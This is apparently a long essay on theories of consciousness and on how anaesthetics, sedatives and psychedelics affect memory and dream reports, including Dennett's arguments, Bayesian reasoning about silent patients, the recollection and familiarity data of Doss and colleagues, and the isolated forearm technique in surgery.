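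Psychedelics are a more serious challenge, because people report experiences in which the self had vanished. If consciousness requires a model of one's own future, it is not obvious whose future the brain is modelling in such a state. Deane instead proposes that experience depends on "subjective valuation", the brain's running estimate, over many timescales at once, of how well its actions are producing the outcomes it expects. In ordinary life this estimate shapes mood and the sense of being in control. He argues that it continues even when the elaborate self built on it disappears. This makes the theory compatible with reports of selflessness, but those reports can no longer test it, because people might not notice whether they had lost or kept the valuation.

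### A beautiful loop

*A beautiful loop* (Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria, 2025) proposes three conditions for consciousness. First, the brain must simulate a world, which determines what the creature can know or act on. Second, interpretations of the input must compete to enter this world model, which admits only those that together reduce uncertainty in the long run. Third, the system must have epistemic depth, meaning that the brain keeps sharing the resulting beliefs throughout the system, so that the world model comes to include the knowledge that it exists.

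They propose a further model that sets the precision at every level. In the bath example, this model would adjust w for all the brain's predictions together, not only for the hand. Organism.earth's page of Laukkonen quotations describes epistemic depth as the precision of a particular content combined with the precision of the signal that loops back. On this account, awareness can vary separately from what a person is aware of. Someone could have very little content and a strong loop, which would fit reports of pure awareness, or rich content and a weak loop.

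Laukkonen and colleagues say that epistemic depth is not self-consciousness, since the knowledge belongs to the whole model and not to a self within it. Friston's 2018 proposal required self-consciousness, so the theory he now shares with Laukkonen and Chandaria is easier to reconcile with ego dissolution. The theory still refers to the future, because it requires interpretations to reduce long-run uncertainty. But this requirement concerns how the brain selects the contents of consciousness, and the person need not have any sense of the future.

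Vivid experience in a brain that had stopped sharing information widely would count against the theory. It would also count against global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain. An experiment that showed the broadcast continuing during vivid experience would not favour either theory.

### How the felt present could shrink

Bellingrath's theory offers a way to allow timeless experience, which the view that experience depends on prediction seems to rule out. He distinguishes the width of the present moment from how fast time seems to pass and from estimates of duration. For example, a listener hears a few notes as a phrase in a single moment of experience, whether or not the concert drags and whether or not she can say how long it lasted.

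Bellingrath argues that physical time does not come in moments with a felt width, so the brain has to infer this width rather than perceive it. He proposes that it does so by simulating itself, representing at each instant what it might do next and what would follow. The further ahead these simulated actions reach, the wider the present feels. If the brain stops computing them, the felt present contracts, in the extreme case to no width at all. Experience continues because the brain still perceives its current input. The man in the bath would still feel that the water is hot but have no sense of being about to get out.

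His evidence is indirect. People who count their own heartbeats more accurately are also better at reproducing a time interval, and studies of both self-perception and timing find activity in the insula, a region that monitors the body. These findings support a link between the sense of self and the sense of time, but they don't show that simulated actions produce it, since attention to the body might improve both heartbeat counting and timing.

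Deane builds on a similar account of ego dissolution under psychedelics, in which the drugs lower the precision of the brain's high-level expectations. The man with numb fingers settled on 32 °C because he trusted his expectation more than his hand. If a drug cut the precision of the expectation from 1 to 0.25, w would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and he would settle on 35 °C. On this account, the same change to beliefs about who one is and what one is doing lets each moment's input overturn them. Long-range plans then have no stable basis, and the model's temporal depth collapses.

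Whether the person would then be unconscious depends on the theory. On a strict reading, Friston's 2018 proposal makes temporal depth necessary for consciousness, so a truly timeless experience would refute it. *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)* (2025) avoids this problem by relying on parametric depth, which means having beliefs about one's own beliefs, such as how reliable they are. A brain can have such beliefs about a single instant. The epistemic depth in the beautiful loop theory also does not require the person to feel any stretch of time.

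The brain might also go on computing future actions unconsciously, just as it predicts the next tone while a person reads, and this possibility makes testing much harder. Someone could truthfully describe a timeless state while her brain was still planning seconds ahead. Her report would refute only the claim that conscious people must have a sense of the future. To test the claim that consciousness requires the brain to plan ahead, experimenters would need evidence that planning had stopped during the reported state, for example that the person did not brace for a puff of air after a signal that had always preceded it.

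### What would count against each theory

The findings in the last column concern a moment when the person is having an experience.

| Theory | Function required | Time span | Drug finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory theory of consciousness | At least one working part of explicit memory, usually working memory | About half a second of delay, then a few seconds | Experience while separate tests show that working memory and access to older memories have both failed |
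| Remembered present | Exchange between current perception and value-category memory | A scene of up to a few seconds; the memory behind it takes years to build | Experience after signals between perceptual and memory areas have stopped |
| Controlled prediction | Automatic prediction of sensory and bodily input | Fractions of a second, longer for the body | Experience after prediction has stopped at every level, including prediction of the body |
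| Temporal depth | A model of what one's own possible actions would lead to | Seconds or more, with no agreed minimum | Experience in someone whose brain has stopped planning even the next movement or shift of attention |
| Subjective valuation | An estimate of how well one's actions are working | Many timescales at once | Experience after that estimate has stopped, not merely after the sense of self has gone |
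| Beautiful loop | A unified world model that the brain shares throughout the system | No fixed span; contents must reduce uncertainty in the long run | Experience after this system-wide sharing has broken down |
| Self-simulation | Simulated future actions, needed for the width of the present but not for experience itself | The moment around now | A felt present of normal width after the simulation of actions has stopped |

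## The view that reports cannot settle the question

To refute any of these theories, a researcher has to find a person who is having an experience while some function is missing. Researchers usually ask about the experience after the person wakes up, which sceptics think is too late. Sceptics accept that someone could be conscious while forming no memories, but they deny that a later report could show it. They also think that a patient who reports nothing gives the anaesthetist little evidence about whether the patient was conscious.

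Sleep researchers have the same problem because they also depend on what people say after waking. *What about dreams?* points out that their laboratories study dream recall rather than dreaming itself.

### From an experience to a report

Nemeth (2022) separates three steps in *The route to recall a dream*: the brain produces the dream, stores a trace of it, and finds the trace again after waking. Two more are worth adding for anaesthesia, since the trace also has to survive waking up in a hospital and the patient has to put it into words. If a woman under propofol dreams that she is walking along a beach with her sister, she can report the dream only if all the later steps succeed.

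A patient who says "I don't remember anything" after sedation may have had no dream, in which case she is correct. If she did dream, she can report it only if her brain encoded the dream as it happened, and sedatives such as midazolam are best known for blocking this encoding. If her brain stored nothing, no interviewer can recover the dream, however soon he asks.

The memory must then survive waking. The patient wakes to a sore throat, bright lights and a nurse asking her name, any of which may interfere with a weak memory. *A graph theory approach to chart the architecture of dream and mind-wandering* suggests that memories of dreams are more vulnerable to such interference than memories of daydreams, because they have to carry over from one state of consciousness to a very different one.

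People can fail to recall an experience even when a memory trace of it survives. The clearest hints of this come from ordinary sleep. For *Structural differences between REM and non-REM dream reports assessed by graph analysis*, researchers woke sleepers 198 times. After about 16 percent of the awakenings from N2, a stage of non-REM sleep, the sleepers felt that they had been dreaming but could not recall any content. These "white dreams" followed only 2 percent of awakenings from REM sleep. The sleepers can't tell whether the content is still stored or was never stored.

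Finally, the woman has to describe what she remembers. *What I make up when I wake up* argues that people who wake from a dream form the impressions they still have into a coherent story, and may smooth out whatever was odd. If she remembers a stretch of sand and her sister's voice, she could report a walk that she never dreamt. Her confidence would not be much evidence that the report is accurate, since ketamine, for example, can leave people surer of their memories than they should be.

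The form of the question matters too. Windt (2013), in *Reporting dream experience*, discusses Eric Schwitzgebel's finding that from about 1930 to 1960 people generally thought dreams contained little colour, and that this opinion reversed in the 1960s. Yet the one study of colour words in individual dream reports from the 1940s found about as many as in later reports. People seem to have been wrong about their dreams in general, though they described particular dreams much as people do now. An anaesthetist should therefore ask the woman what she saw, rather than whether she generally dreams under anaesthesia.

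### What a remembered experience cannot show

If she does describe the beach, her brain must have kept the dream until the interview, so her report can't be evidence of consciousness without memory formation, however much else she has forgotten. The same goes for a volunteer who describes a psilocybin trip a week later, even one in which the self seemed to vanish. If he truthfully says that he couldn't recall his own name at the height of the trip, that would be evidence that he had lost access to older memories, but he was still forming a new one.

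Collecting more reports doesn't solve this problem. The more completely a drug blocks memory encoding, the fewer people have anything to report, and those who do are the ones whose encoding it blocked least.

A report in the first seconds after waking is a partial exception, because the woman might still be holding the end of the dream in working memory without having stored it for longer. If she described the beach at once and ten minutes later remembered neither the beach nor describing it, she would be a reasonable example of experience without lasting memory. But the evidence would be what she said on waking, and she would still have needed working memory to say it.

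This limit applies to memory but not to foresight. A person can remember an experience during which she expected nothing, so her later report, if accurate, could in principle be evidence that consciousness does not require foresight.

### A drug that erases the operation

The best-known version of the worry about silent patients comes from the philosopher Dennett, in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978; also in *Brainstorms*, 1981). The essay starts from a real medical mistake. Curare paralyses the muscles but does not relieve pain. In the 1940s, as Dennett tells it, some doctors mistook it for a general anaesthetic and operated on patients who had received nothing else. The patients lay still, but when the drug wore off they complained that they had felt every stroke of the scalpel. The doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most were infants and small children,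 until a colleague took curare himself and confirmed their account.

Dennett then imagines a drug that has no effect on experience or memory for some hours, then erases all memory of those hours. A surgical patient given this drug with curare would lie motionless, suffer throughout, and later have no complaints. Most people feel that this would be no substitute for an anaesthetic, even if it were cheaper and safer. Dennett asks how we know that the anaesthetics now in use do anything better. Anaesthetists already give paralysing drugs, and several of their other drugs cause amnesia. One prominent anaesthetist told him that when doctors suspected a patient had been awake, they sometimes gave scopolamine "to get us off the hook".

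Dennett argues that stillness during surgery and silence after it are not enough to show that a patient was unconscious, so the case for anaesthetics has to rest on what they do in the brain. He says in a footnote that he is not arguing that nobody can ever know, since electrodes on the motor nerves could let a paralysed patient signal during the operation.

Dennett thought general anaesthetics prevent pain by suppressing the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem that keeps the cortex aroused. Signals from a wound still reach the cortex but die out without spreading, so the brain never finishes interpreting them as pain. His explanation depends on the premise that pain requires a finished interpretation. He chose that premise because it explains a lot, such as why wounded soldiers may ignore their injuries and then complain bitterly about a clumsy needle. He admitted that ordinary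 intuitions about pain contradict one another and that any scientific definition will be somewhat arbitrary. A sceptic can therefore accept the physiology and still reject his conclusion that anaesthetised patients feel no pain.

Dennett also mentions a suggestion by the researcher Mary Brazier that anaesthesia might be a continuous amnesia, in which the patient forgets each moment as it passes. Such a patient would keep nothing long enough to recognise it as pain, whereas a patient on Dennett's imaginary drug can dread the next cut because she remembers the last one. Both would say the same thing in the recovery room, but a memory theorist would call the patient on the imaginary drug conscious and would have good reason to doubt that the other was.

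In his later book *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett went further. Windt quotes him as making "'writing it down' in memory criterial for consciousness", so that an experience has no reality apart from its later effects, including those on memory. If he is right, the patient on curare still suffers, because her pain shapes hours of thought before the drug erases the memory. But there could be no experience that left no trace, even for a moment. This removes part of the sceptic's problem by making some very brief memory necessary by definition, and anyone who thinks a pain can hurt without leaving a trace will reject the definition.

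### How many dreams go missing

Interviews about dreams under anaesthesia suggest that people may forget many of them. In a review covering 87,866 people, Sikka and colleagues found that often 40 to 80 percent of volunteers in experiments recalled a dream, compared with typically 3 to 8 percent of patients in large clinical trials. They think this is probably because memories of these dreams are fragile, not because patients dream less. Surgical patients usually receive several drugs, wake up amid noise and discomfort, and may wait hours for an interview. Volunteers usually receive one drug, wake in a quiet laboratory and answer questions immediately, and they know from the consent form that they will be asked.

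Drug comparisons provide some evidence for this explanation, in addition to the higher recall in prompt interviews. In one study, patients who received scopolamine recalled fewer dreams than patients who received the related drug atropine, and in another, flumazenil, which reverses midazolam-like sedatives, increased recall. But seven of the eleven adult studies of such sedatives found no significant effect on recall. The volunteers may also have been more lightly sedated. In one experiment, 93 percent recalled dreams after dexmedetomidine, but 23 percent had also been aware of their surroundings. Some of the gap may therefore be a real difference in how often people dream.

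If fragile memory does explain most of it, silence is nearly worthless as evidence. The figures in the following illustration are round numbers, not measurements. Suppose that 60 percent of surgical patients dream, which is the middle of the experimental range, and that 5 percent report a dream. Of 1,000 patients, 600 dream and 50 report it, so about 8 percent of the dreams survive. The other 950 report nothing, and 550 of them dreamt:

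chance that a silent patient dreamt = (600 − 50) ÷ (1,000 − 50) ≈ 58 percent

Before the interview the chance was 60 percent, so her silence has changed it by about two points.

The calculation assumes that surgical patients dream as often as volunteers, that nobody reports a dream they didn't have, and that the anaesthetist has no other information about the patient, such as which drugs she received. The result depends heavily on the first two assumptions.

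| Patients who dream | Patients who report a dream | Dreams that survive | Chance that a silent patient dreamt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 8% | 58% |
| 60% | 55% | 92% | 11% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 5% |

When patients are interviewed promptly and few dreams are forgotten, as in the middle row, the lack of a report is quite good evidence that there was no dream. The clinical trials alone can't distinguish the top row from the bottom one, because 5 percent of patients would report a dream in either case.

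False reports would make the problem worse. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 patients dreamt, as before, but that 20 of the 50 who reported a dream had not had one. Then 60 percent of the patients who reported a dream had dreamt (30 of 50), and so had 60 percent of those who reported none (570 of 950). The anaesthetist would therefore learn nothing about whether a patient had dreamt from whether the patient reported a dream.

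Even if the top row is right, it does not show consciousness without memory formation. The 550 dreamers who reported nothing may have formed memories of their dreams and lost them before reaching the recovery room.

### Reports without experiences

It is unclear how often people report dreams they didn't have. Sikka and colleagues describe a protocol that produced 93 percent dream recall after propofol, but it combined suggestions about dreaming beforehand with a gentle awakening and an immediate interview. The suggestions may have caused dreams, helped people remember them, or led some to report what they thought the staff wanted to hear.

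Dennett considered a more radical possibility in *Are Dreams Experiences?*, another essay in *Brainstorms*. On this view, which Windt calls the cassette theory, the sleeping brain composes a story unconsciously and loads it into memory at the moment of waking, like a cassette into a player. The sleeper then remembers a dream she never experienced, and she could not tell it from one she had experienced. If this happened to the woman under propofol, the walk on the beach first became conscious as a memory. Evidence about when dreams under anaesthesia happen can help test this possibility, but a description of the dream alone cannot.

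Windt tests the cassette theory against findings from sleep research. People with a certain sleep disorder act out fights and chases during REM sleep and often describe the same events when they wake. A defender of the theory can reply that the unconscious story moved their limbs, or that only these unusual dreams are conscious. Since the defender can explain away any finding like this, Windt concludes that the theory isn't a real scientific rival. She argues that researchers should trust dream reports collected promptly and under good conditions, because experience during sleep best explains them.

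This seems right for a volunteer who describes a dream within a minute of waking, but much less convincing for a patient who reports nothing. Windt extends the same trust to reports of not having dreamt, as the first sleep laboratories did. In 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman questioned sleepers 27 times during rapid eye movements and heard detailed dreams 20 times. Early researchers took the frequent lack of reports after other stages as strong evidence that those stages were dreamless. But in the study of 198 awakenings, sleepers reported dreams after 72 percent of the awakenings from N2 sleep. If researchers were wrong to infer dreamlessness from silence in healthy sleepers, silence is a poor guide to what people experience on drugs that block memory.

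### Signs given at the time

Evidence for experience without memory formation therefore has to come from something that happens during the experience. In sleep research, for example, some people can become aware that they are dreaming and move their eyes in a pattern they agreed on with the experimenter beforehand. Electrodes record the movement whether or not the sleeper remembers making it. But as Windt notes, researchers also need the sleeper to confirm the dream after waking, to rule out false signals. This requirement excludes sleepers who signal and then forget, although their cases are the most relevant to whether experience can occur without memory formation.

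A patient who signals during surgery and forms no memory of it would be an example of consciousness without that memory, provided that she felt something when she signalled. One objection is that anyone who signals must be partly awake. The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in the 1950s that a sound sleeper cannot, by definition, be conscious in any way, so someone who talks in his sleep is not fully asleep. Even if Malcolm was right about the word "sleep", the patient would still be an example of consciousness without that memory, whether or not we call her anaesthetised.

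Brain recordings are another possible sign. Mallett, Konkoly and colleagues, in *New strategies for the cognitive science of dreaming*, describe measures that track the content of dreams as they happen, so that researchers need not rely on reports alone. But researchers must first find out which brain activity goes with dreaming, and the obvious way is to compare people who report a dream with people who don't. In the illustration, 58 percent of the patients who reported no dream had dreamt, so the comparison would largely pick out brain activity that helps people remember dreams.

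A deliberate signal avoids that problem, but it does not show at which stage the memory failed. To find out, the experimenter would have to test her memory during the operation, for instance by asking her, a minute after she squeezes, to squeeze again if she had heard a particular word.

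## Which parts of memory the drugs impair

Researchers find out which stage of memory a drug impairs by controlling when volunteers take it. In the usual experiment, volunteers study a list of words or pictures, wait, and then try to pick out the ones they studied from a mixture of old and new. They can take the drug before studying the list, straight after, or just before the test.

### The timing of the dose

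If volunteers take a drug before studying a list and are tested a day or more later, the drug has worn off and cannot have interfered with retrieval. But it was still active after they finished studying, so it may have impaired encoding, consolidation or both. Another group therefore studies the list sober and takes the drug immediately afterwards. If this later dose does not impair memory, the earlier dose probably impaired encoding. To study retrieval, people learn the list sober and take the drug on another day, shortly before the test.

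Alcohol, the sleeping pill zolpidem and the benzodiazepine triazolam, a relative of midazolam, can wipe out memory of what happens after the dose. Yet they improve memory of a list studied just before it, according to Doss, Samaha and colleagues (2022) in *Unique Effects of Sedatives, Dissociatives, Psychedelics, Stimulants, and Cannabinoids on Episodic Memory*, later published in *Psychological Review*. Perhaps the drug stops new memories from forming and interfering with the list. It may also help consolidate the list, since people who took zolpidem after learning and then napped had stronger slow brain waves and more of the short bursts of activity that accompany consolidation in sleep. On either explanation, the drugs impair memory for events that happen while they are active, so Doss and colleagues attribute the impairment to encoding.

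Researchers who study anaesthetics place the impairment slightly later. Lindsay, Adapa and colleagues (2025), in *The amnesic effects of propofol on functional connectivity in the hippocampus*, cite experiments in which propofol and midazolam caused severe amnesia at doses too low to put people to sleep. Dexmedetomidine and the anaesthetic thiopental caused only mild amnesia, and the painkiller fentanyl caused almost none. One hypothesis is that thiopental and dexmedetomidine make people too drowsy to take in the material, while propofol and midazolam disrupt the early consolidation of material people have already taken in.

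These accounts may be compatible. A sleeping pill takes many minutes to reach the brain, so a dose taken after learning may arrive too late to affect the earliest stabilisation of the memory of the list.

### Telling recollection from familiarity

People can lose recollection, which brings back details, but keep familiarity, the bare sense of having met something before. Those with damage to the hippocampus can typically list almost none of the words they studied, but they do better than chance at recognising them.

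An answer of "old" on a recognition test could come from either process. Doss and colleagues separate them by using people's confidence, which volunteers had rated on a scale that usually ran from "definitely new" to "definitely old". The model treats recollection as all or nothing and familiarity as a matter of degree:

chance of calling an old word old = R + (1 − R) × F

R is the chance that a volunteer recollects an old word. F is the chance that an old word she does not recollect feels familiar enough for her to call it old. If R is 0.3 and F is 0.5, she recognises 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 percent, of the old words.

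F depends on how strict she is. If researchers count only her most confident answers, she almost never calls a new word old, F falls towards zero, and she recollects most of the old words she still recognises. As they include less confident answers, she accepts more old words and more new ones. Researchers use the way these two rates rise together to estimate how much more familiar old words felt than new ones, measured in standard deviations.

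A drug that made people confidently "recognise" new words would push the method's estimate of R towards zero, even if they recollected as many old words as before. Some psychologists think a single process can explain the same data.

### Ten data sets

Doss and colleagues applied this model to ten earlier data sets covering 28 drug conditions. The table gives the main results for sedatives, dissociatives and psilocybin when volunteers took the drug before learning. Dextromethorphan is a cough medicine that acts as a dissociative in large doses. Doses are per 70 kg of body weight, except for ketamine, which the experimenters injected into a muscle and measured per kilogram. A change of −0.43 in recollection means that the share of words volunteers recollected was 43 percentage points lower than on placebo. Changes in familiarity are in standard deviations.

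| Drug and dose | Change in recollection | Change in familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Triazolam, 0.2 mg | −0.10 | Not significant |
| Triazolam, 0.25 mg | −0.28 | −0.39 |
| Triazolam, 0.4 mg | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| Triazolam, 0.5 mg | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Ketamine, 0.2 mg/kg | −0.21 | Not significant |
| Ketamine, 0.4 mg/kg | −0.17 | Not significant |
| Dextromethorphan, 100 mg | −0.08 | Not significant |
| Dextromethorphan, 200 mg | −0.17 | Not significant |
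| Dextromethorphan, 300 mg | −0.13 | −0.51 |
| Dextromethorphan, 400 mg | −0.18 | −0.23, not significant |
| Psilocybin, 10 mg | −0.07 | Not significant |
| Psilocybin, 20 mg | −0.21 | +0.12, not significant |
| Psilocybin, 30 mg | −0.14 | +0.22, not significant |

Triazolam impaired both recollection and familiarity, and the impairment grew steeply with the dose. Zolpidem also impaired both, familiarity at least as much as recollection. Drinkers call it a blackout when they lose the details of an evening and even the sense that it happened.

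Doss and colleagues conclude that dissociatives also impair both recollection and familiarity, but this conclusion depends mostly on the 300 mg dose of dextromethorphan. Ketamine clearly reduced only recollection. However, with 15 volunteers, the estimate of its effect on familiarity at 0.4 mg/kg was too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss.

The summary "recollection down, familiarity up" overstates the psilocybin results. The 95 percent intervals for recollection at 10 and 30 mg just include zero, and no rise in familiarity was significant. Still, it is notable that familiarity did not fall. In PsyPost's *Scientists reveal a weird effect of psychedelics on memory*, Doss said that every other drug that impaired recollection also impaired familiarity, at least at higher doses. MDMA, which partly acts on the serotonin 2A receptor, produced a similar pattern to psilocybin's.

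A stronger sense of familiarity doesn't necessarily mean better memory. Someone who finds a face familiar but can't recall why may wrongly conclude that they have met the person. *Psilocybin and 2C-B at Encoding Distort Episodic Familiarity* (2024) reports that both psilocybin and 2C-B, a synthetic psychedelic, distort familiarity. The review *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* describes the distortion this way: people later tend to feel they have encountered things that only resemble what they saw on the drug. It also warns that vivid memories of one's own past recalled under psychedelics may be inaccurate.

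### The ayahuasca exception

One field study, *Ayahuasca enhances the formation of hippocampal-dependent episodic memory*, found the opposite for recollection. In it, 24 members of the Santo Daime church, which uses ayahuasca as a sacrament, took one memory test sober and a second 24 hours later, after drinking the brew. Ayahuasca contains DMT and beta-carbolines, which stop the gut and liver from breaking the DMT down.

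About 160 minutes after drinking, the participants looked at three drawn scenes for 40 seconds each. They then read descriptions that mentioned some objects missing from the drawings, and answered 72 questions about what the drawings had contained. Accuracy and recollection improved, although the researchers had predicted worse memory and more false memories. Familiarity and false memory did not change.

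The design can't show that ayahuasca caused the improvement. Everyone took the sober test first, so practice may have helped, although practice alone would not obviously explain why scores for resisting the false descriptions didn't change. The participants chose their own doses and knew what they were drinking, and there was no placebo. They had attended 563 ceremonies on average, so they may have learned to concentrate while on the drug in a way first-time users could not. They also learned and answered under its influence, so the study can't separate its effects on encoding from its effects on retrieval.

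Ayahuasca is also a poor proxy for psilocybin. The average dose contained about 3 mg of DMT and 171 mg of beta-carbolines, which raise the levels of transmitters such as serotonin and dopamine. Moclobemide, another drug that works this way, can reverse the memory loss that scopolamine causes. The study is therefore modest evidence that people can form detailed memories on ayahuasca, and weak evidence against the impairments that researchers found with psilocybin in placebo-controlled experiments.

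The wider literature does not resolve the disagreement. The meta-analysis *Cognitive functioning associated with acute and subacute effects of classic psychedelics* found no significant memory impairment overall, but it did find one under MDMA. The estimated impairment under psychedelics was nearly as large but much less certain, and the meta-analysis could not detect a difference between them and MDMA.

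### Propofol in people who still answer

Lindsay and colleagues gave propofol to 25 healthy volunteers aged 19 to 53 to see whether it impaired memory at a dose expected to leave most of them responsive. Volunteers heard words and pressed a button to classify each as living or non-living, once before the infusion and again during it. At least half an hour after the infusion stopped, the researchers tested how well the volunteers could tell these words from new ones.

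Most volunteers kept answering during sedation. The median volunteer missed 2.5 percent of the words, the average response slowed only from 1.11 to 1.23 seconds, and errors did not increase significantly. But the recognition score fell from 1.00 to 0.264 on an index where zero means guessing. For a volunteer with no bias towards answering "old" or "new", that means going from about 69 percent correct to about 55 percent, where guessing would give 50. The effect on memory was two and a half times as large as the effect on response time.

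The average was still about three standard errors above guessing, so the volunteers as a group retained a little, though some individuals may have retained nothing. An earlier analysis of the same volunteers detected no familiarity or unconscious influence of the words. In Deeprose and Andrade's experiment, by contrast, surgical patients completed words they had heard under propofol. The volunteers' plasma samples also contained less propofol than planned, averaging 0.70 micrograms per millilitre against a target of 1.2.

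Brain scans taken soon after the word task gave a possible explanation. Under propofol, activity in the hippocampus rose and fell less closely with activity in the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the back of the brain. In one set of hippocampal layers, this change was linked to how well volunteers later remembered the words. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that the precuneus matters more for consolidation than researchers had thought.

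The evidence that propofol impaired memory is stronger than the evidence linking memory to hippocampal coupling. Two other parts of the hippocampus showed this link only under a looser statistical threshold. For the hippocampus as a whole, memory was linked to coupling with the thalamus. The researchers had chosen the number of volunteers for a different analysis. Propofol could also have weakened the coupling and the memories separately.

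A volunteer who correctly classifies "otter" as living, but later cannot tell it from a word she never heard, comes close to Koch and Tononi's description of a conscious person without lasting memory. But her response, like that of the surgical patients who squeeze a hand, does not prove that she felt anything.

### Confidence in memories

A drug can also change how much people trust their memories, which matters to anaesthetists who rely on interviews. *Effects of ketamine on brain function during metacognition of episodic memory* (Lehmann, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 volunteers on a steady low dose of ketamine with 29 on a placebo. Everyone studied 120 words before the infusion. About an hour later, during the infusion, they judged whether words were old or new and rated their confidence.

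Ketamine made people more confident in these judgements but did not make the judgements less accurate. Their confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right, though this effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how well each person did on the memory test. The overconfidence is therefore the firmer result.

Next, the volunteers studied 100 new words while still on ketamine, and took a test an hour after the infusion ended. Lehmann and colleagues found that the drug did not significantly affect test scores, although it had altered the volunteers' state of consciousness on every scale of the questionnaire. This seems to conflict with the loss of recollection in the data that Doss and colleagues reanalysed. The task may explain part of the difference. An earlier experiment found that ketamine impairs memory only for words that people process at an intermediate depth,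 and Lehmann's volunteers either judged how pleasant a word was (deep) or counted its syllables (shallow).

The timing of interviews therefore involves a trade-off. An anaesthetist who questions a patient as soon as the patient wakes can record a dream before it fades, but if the patient was given ketamine, enough may remain in the blood to make the patient overconfident about what they remember. Waiting until the next day avoids this overconfidence, but by then the patient will have forgotten the dream.

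Sedatives seem to impair people's ability to judge their own memories less than researchers once thought. Older studies found that people on sedatives judged their memories badly, but they used a measure that falls whenever memory itself falls. Using a measure that corrects for this, Doss and colleagues found little impairment, so people can remember an evening very poorly and know that they do.

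### Working memory

The clearest comparison of working memory under a psychedelic and a dissociative comes from Barrett, Carbonaro and colleagues (2018), in *Double-blind comparison of the two hallucinogens psilocybin and dextromethorphan*. Twenty people with long experience of hallucinogens each had five sessions, one with a placebo, three with psilocybin (10, 20 and 30 mg) and one with 400 mg of dextromethorphan. Neither they nor the staff knew which drug they had taken. Doss and colleagues later used the word-memory scores from these sessions for the psilocybin rows of the table.

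In the working memory test, volunteers watched a stream of letters. In the easy version, they pressed a button whenever they saw an X. In the hard version, they pressed it whenever a letter matched the one two places earlier, so they had to keep updating what they held in mind. Psilocybin reduced accuracy on the hard version, more so at higher doses, but not on the easy one. Dextromethorphan slowed correct answers on the hard version but did not clearly reduce accuracy, and it made volunteers press too readily on the easy version.

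Both drugs impaired episodic memory, reducing the number of words that volunteers could recall about three hours after studying them, and dextromethorphan had the larger effect. In the same volunteers, psilocybin impaired working memory more than dextromethorphan did. The drugs are therefore unlikely to simply reduce one general ability to remember. The results also mean that a volunteer's poor word recall is not a reliable measure of their working memory. Ketamine blocks the same receptor as dextromethorphan but may affect working memory differently.

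Two hours after the capsule, when the drug effects were near their strongest, the volunteers also took a short clinical test for delirium. People taking the test give the date, for example, and repeat three words and recall them shortly afterwards. A score of 24 or higher out of 30 counts as normal. Only one score, from a volunteer on dextromethorphan, was below 26. People whose perception and mood had changed drastically could still hold a question in mind and answer it.

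### How much memory was left

These averages leave out some of the most affected people. Four volunteers on dextromethorphan and three on 30 mg of psilocybin were too impaired to finish all the tasks. Two of those on dextromethorphan could do none of them, and one on psilocybin could do none for the first three hours. In another data set, twelve volunteers took rising doses of dextromethorphan, in principle up to 800 mg. Doss and colleagues left out every dose above 300 mg, the highest at which all twelve could complete the memory test.

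A person may abandon a letter task because she is frightened, nauseous or absorbed in what she sees, rather than because she cannot remember the letters. The missing scores therefore do not show that these volunteers had vivid experiences and no working memory.

The volunteers who did finish also don't provide a case of someone without working memory, because even the easy version of the letter task requires remembering for several minutes that X is the target. A test that depends on following instructions can show that working memory has got worse, but it can hardly show that a person who is still cooperating has none.

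The drugs come much closer to abolishing lasting memory. Propofol reduced recognition almost to the level of guessing in people who could still classify words, and 0.5 mg of triazolam made people lose recollection of more than half of a word list. Researchers have also combined a sedative with a psychedelic to separate an experience from the memory of it. Blossom's *Co-administration of midazolam and psilocybin* summarises a study that found a dose of midazolam at which people still had a conscious psychedelic experience but remembered it less well afterwards. The impairment was partial, so some of the experience still reached lasting memory.

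In these experiments, the closest case to a loss of working memory was one volunteer in the propofol study who responded to none of the words during sedation. As with other unresponsive people, the lack of response does not show whether the volunteer was experiencing anything.

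## Patients who respond during surgery and remember nothing

A surgical patient who responds while presumed unconscious is much more informative than a volunteer who stops responding. Anaesthetists have looked for such responses since the 1970s, when M. E. Tunstall introduced the isolated forearm technique for women having caesarean sections.

### How the technique works

The University of Auckland describes a recent version of the test, for patients aged 18 to 40:

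1. Before the operation, the researchers check that the patient can follow the commands while awake.
2. In the operating theatre, they put an extra blood pressure cuff around the forearm that has no drip in it.
3. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic as usual. Before the muscle relaxant goes in, staff inflate the cuff to 50 mmHg above the patient's systolic pressure, the peak pressure in the arteries, so that no blood carrying the relaxant can reach the hand.
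4. Just before the anaesthetist inserts the breathing tube, a researcher says the patient's name and asks her to squeeze.
5. Within 10 seconds of the tube passing the vocal cords, the researcher begins a longer series of commands, which takes up to two minutes.
6. A nerve stimulator then confirms that the hand could have moved. After 20 minutes, staff let the cuff down.
7. In the recovery room, the researchers test the patient for confusion and for memory of words. They interview her within a day and again after a week.

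Step 6 matters because muscle relaxant leaking past the cuff would make a responsive patient look unresponsive. If the patient squeezes, the anaesthetist decides whether to deepen the anaesthetic. When the hand is within reach, the researchers repeat the short commands at the first incision and then every 30 minutes.

The technique detects only connected consciousness. In one study, none of 13 women who had caesareans after an injection of ketamine responded. They may still have been conscious, because ketamine often leaves people dreaming, and a dreamer who can't hear the command won't squeeze. Some patients may also hear the command but be too weak to move.

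### How often patients respond

*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports tests on 260 adults during routine anaesthesia at six sites in several countries. Twelve of them, or 4.6 percent, responded after the tube went in, and five of the twelve signalled with a further squeeze that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned later could recall anything from the operation. The average age was 39 among the responders and 51 among the others. The researchers called the 4.6 percent figure conservative. Bonhomme and colleagues explain that the researchers did not count unclear responses or test anyone during the rest of the operation.

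Older studies found much higher rates. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies with 1,131 patients, of whom 393 (35 percent) responded at some point. Excluding the 2017 study raises the rate to 44 percent. But many of these studies used deliberately low doses, according to *Making brain monitoring routine*, and Linassi and colleagues judged 16 of the 34 drug regimens too light. Only seven of the studies were randomised. Results ranged from 47 responders among 50 women in one group to none among 68 patients in another, so the overall average means little.

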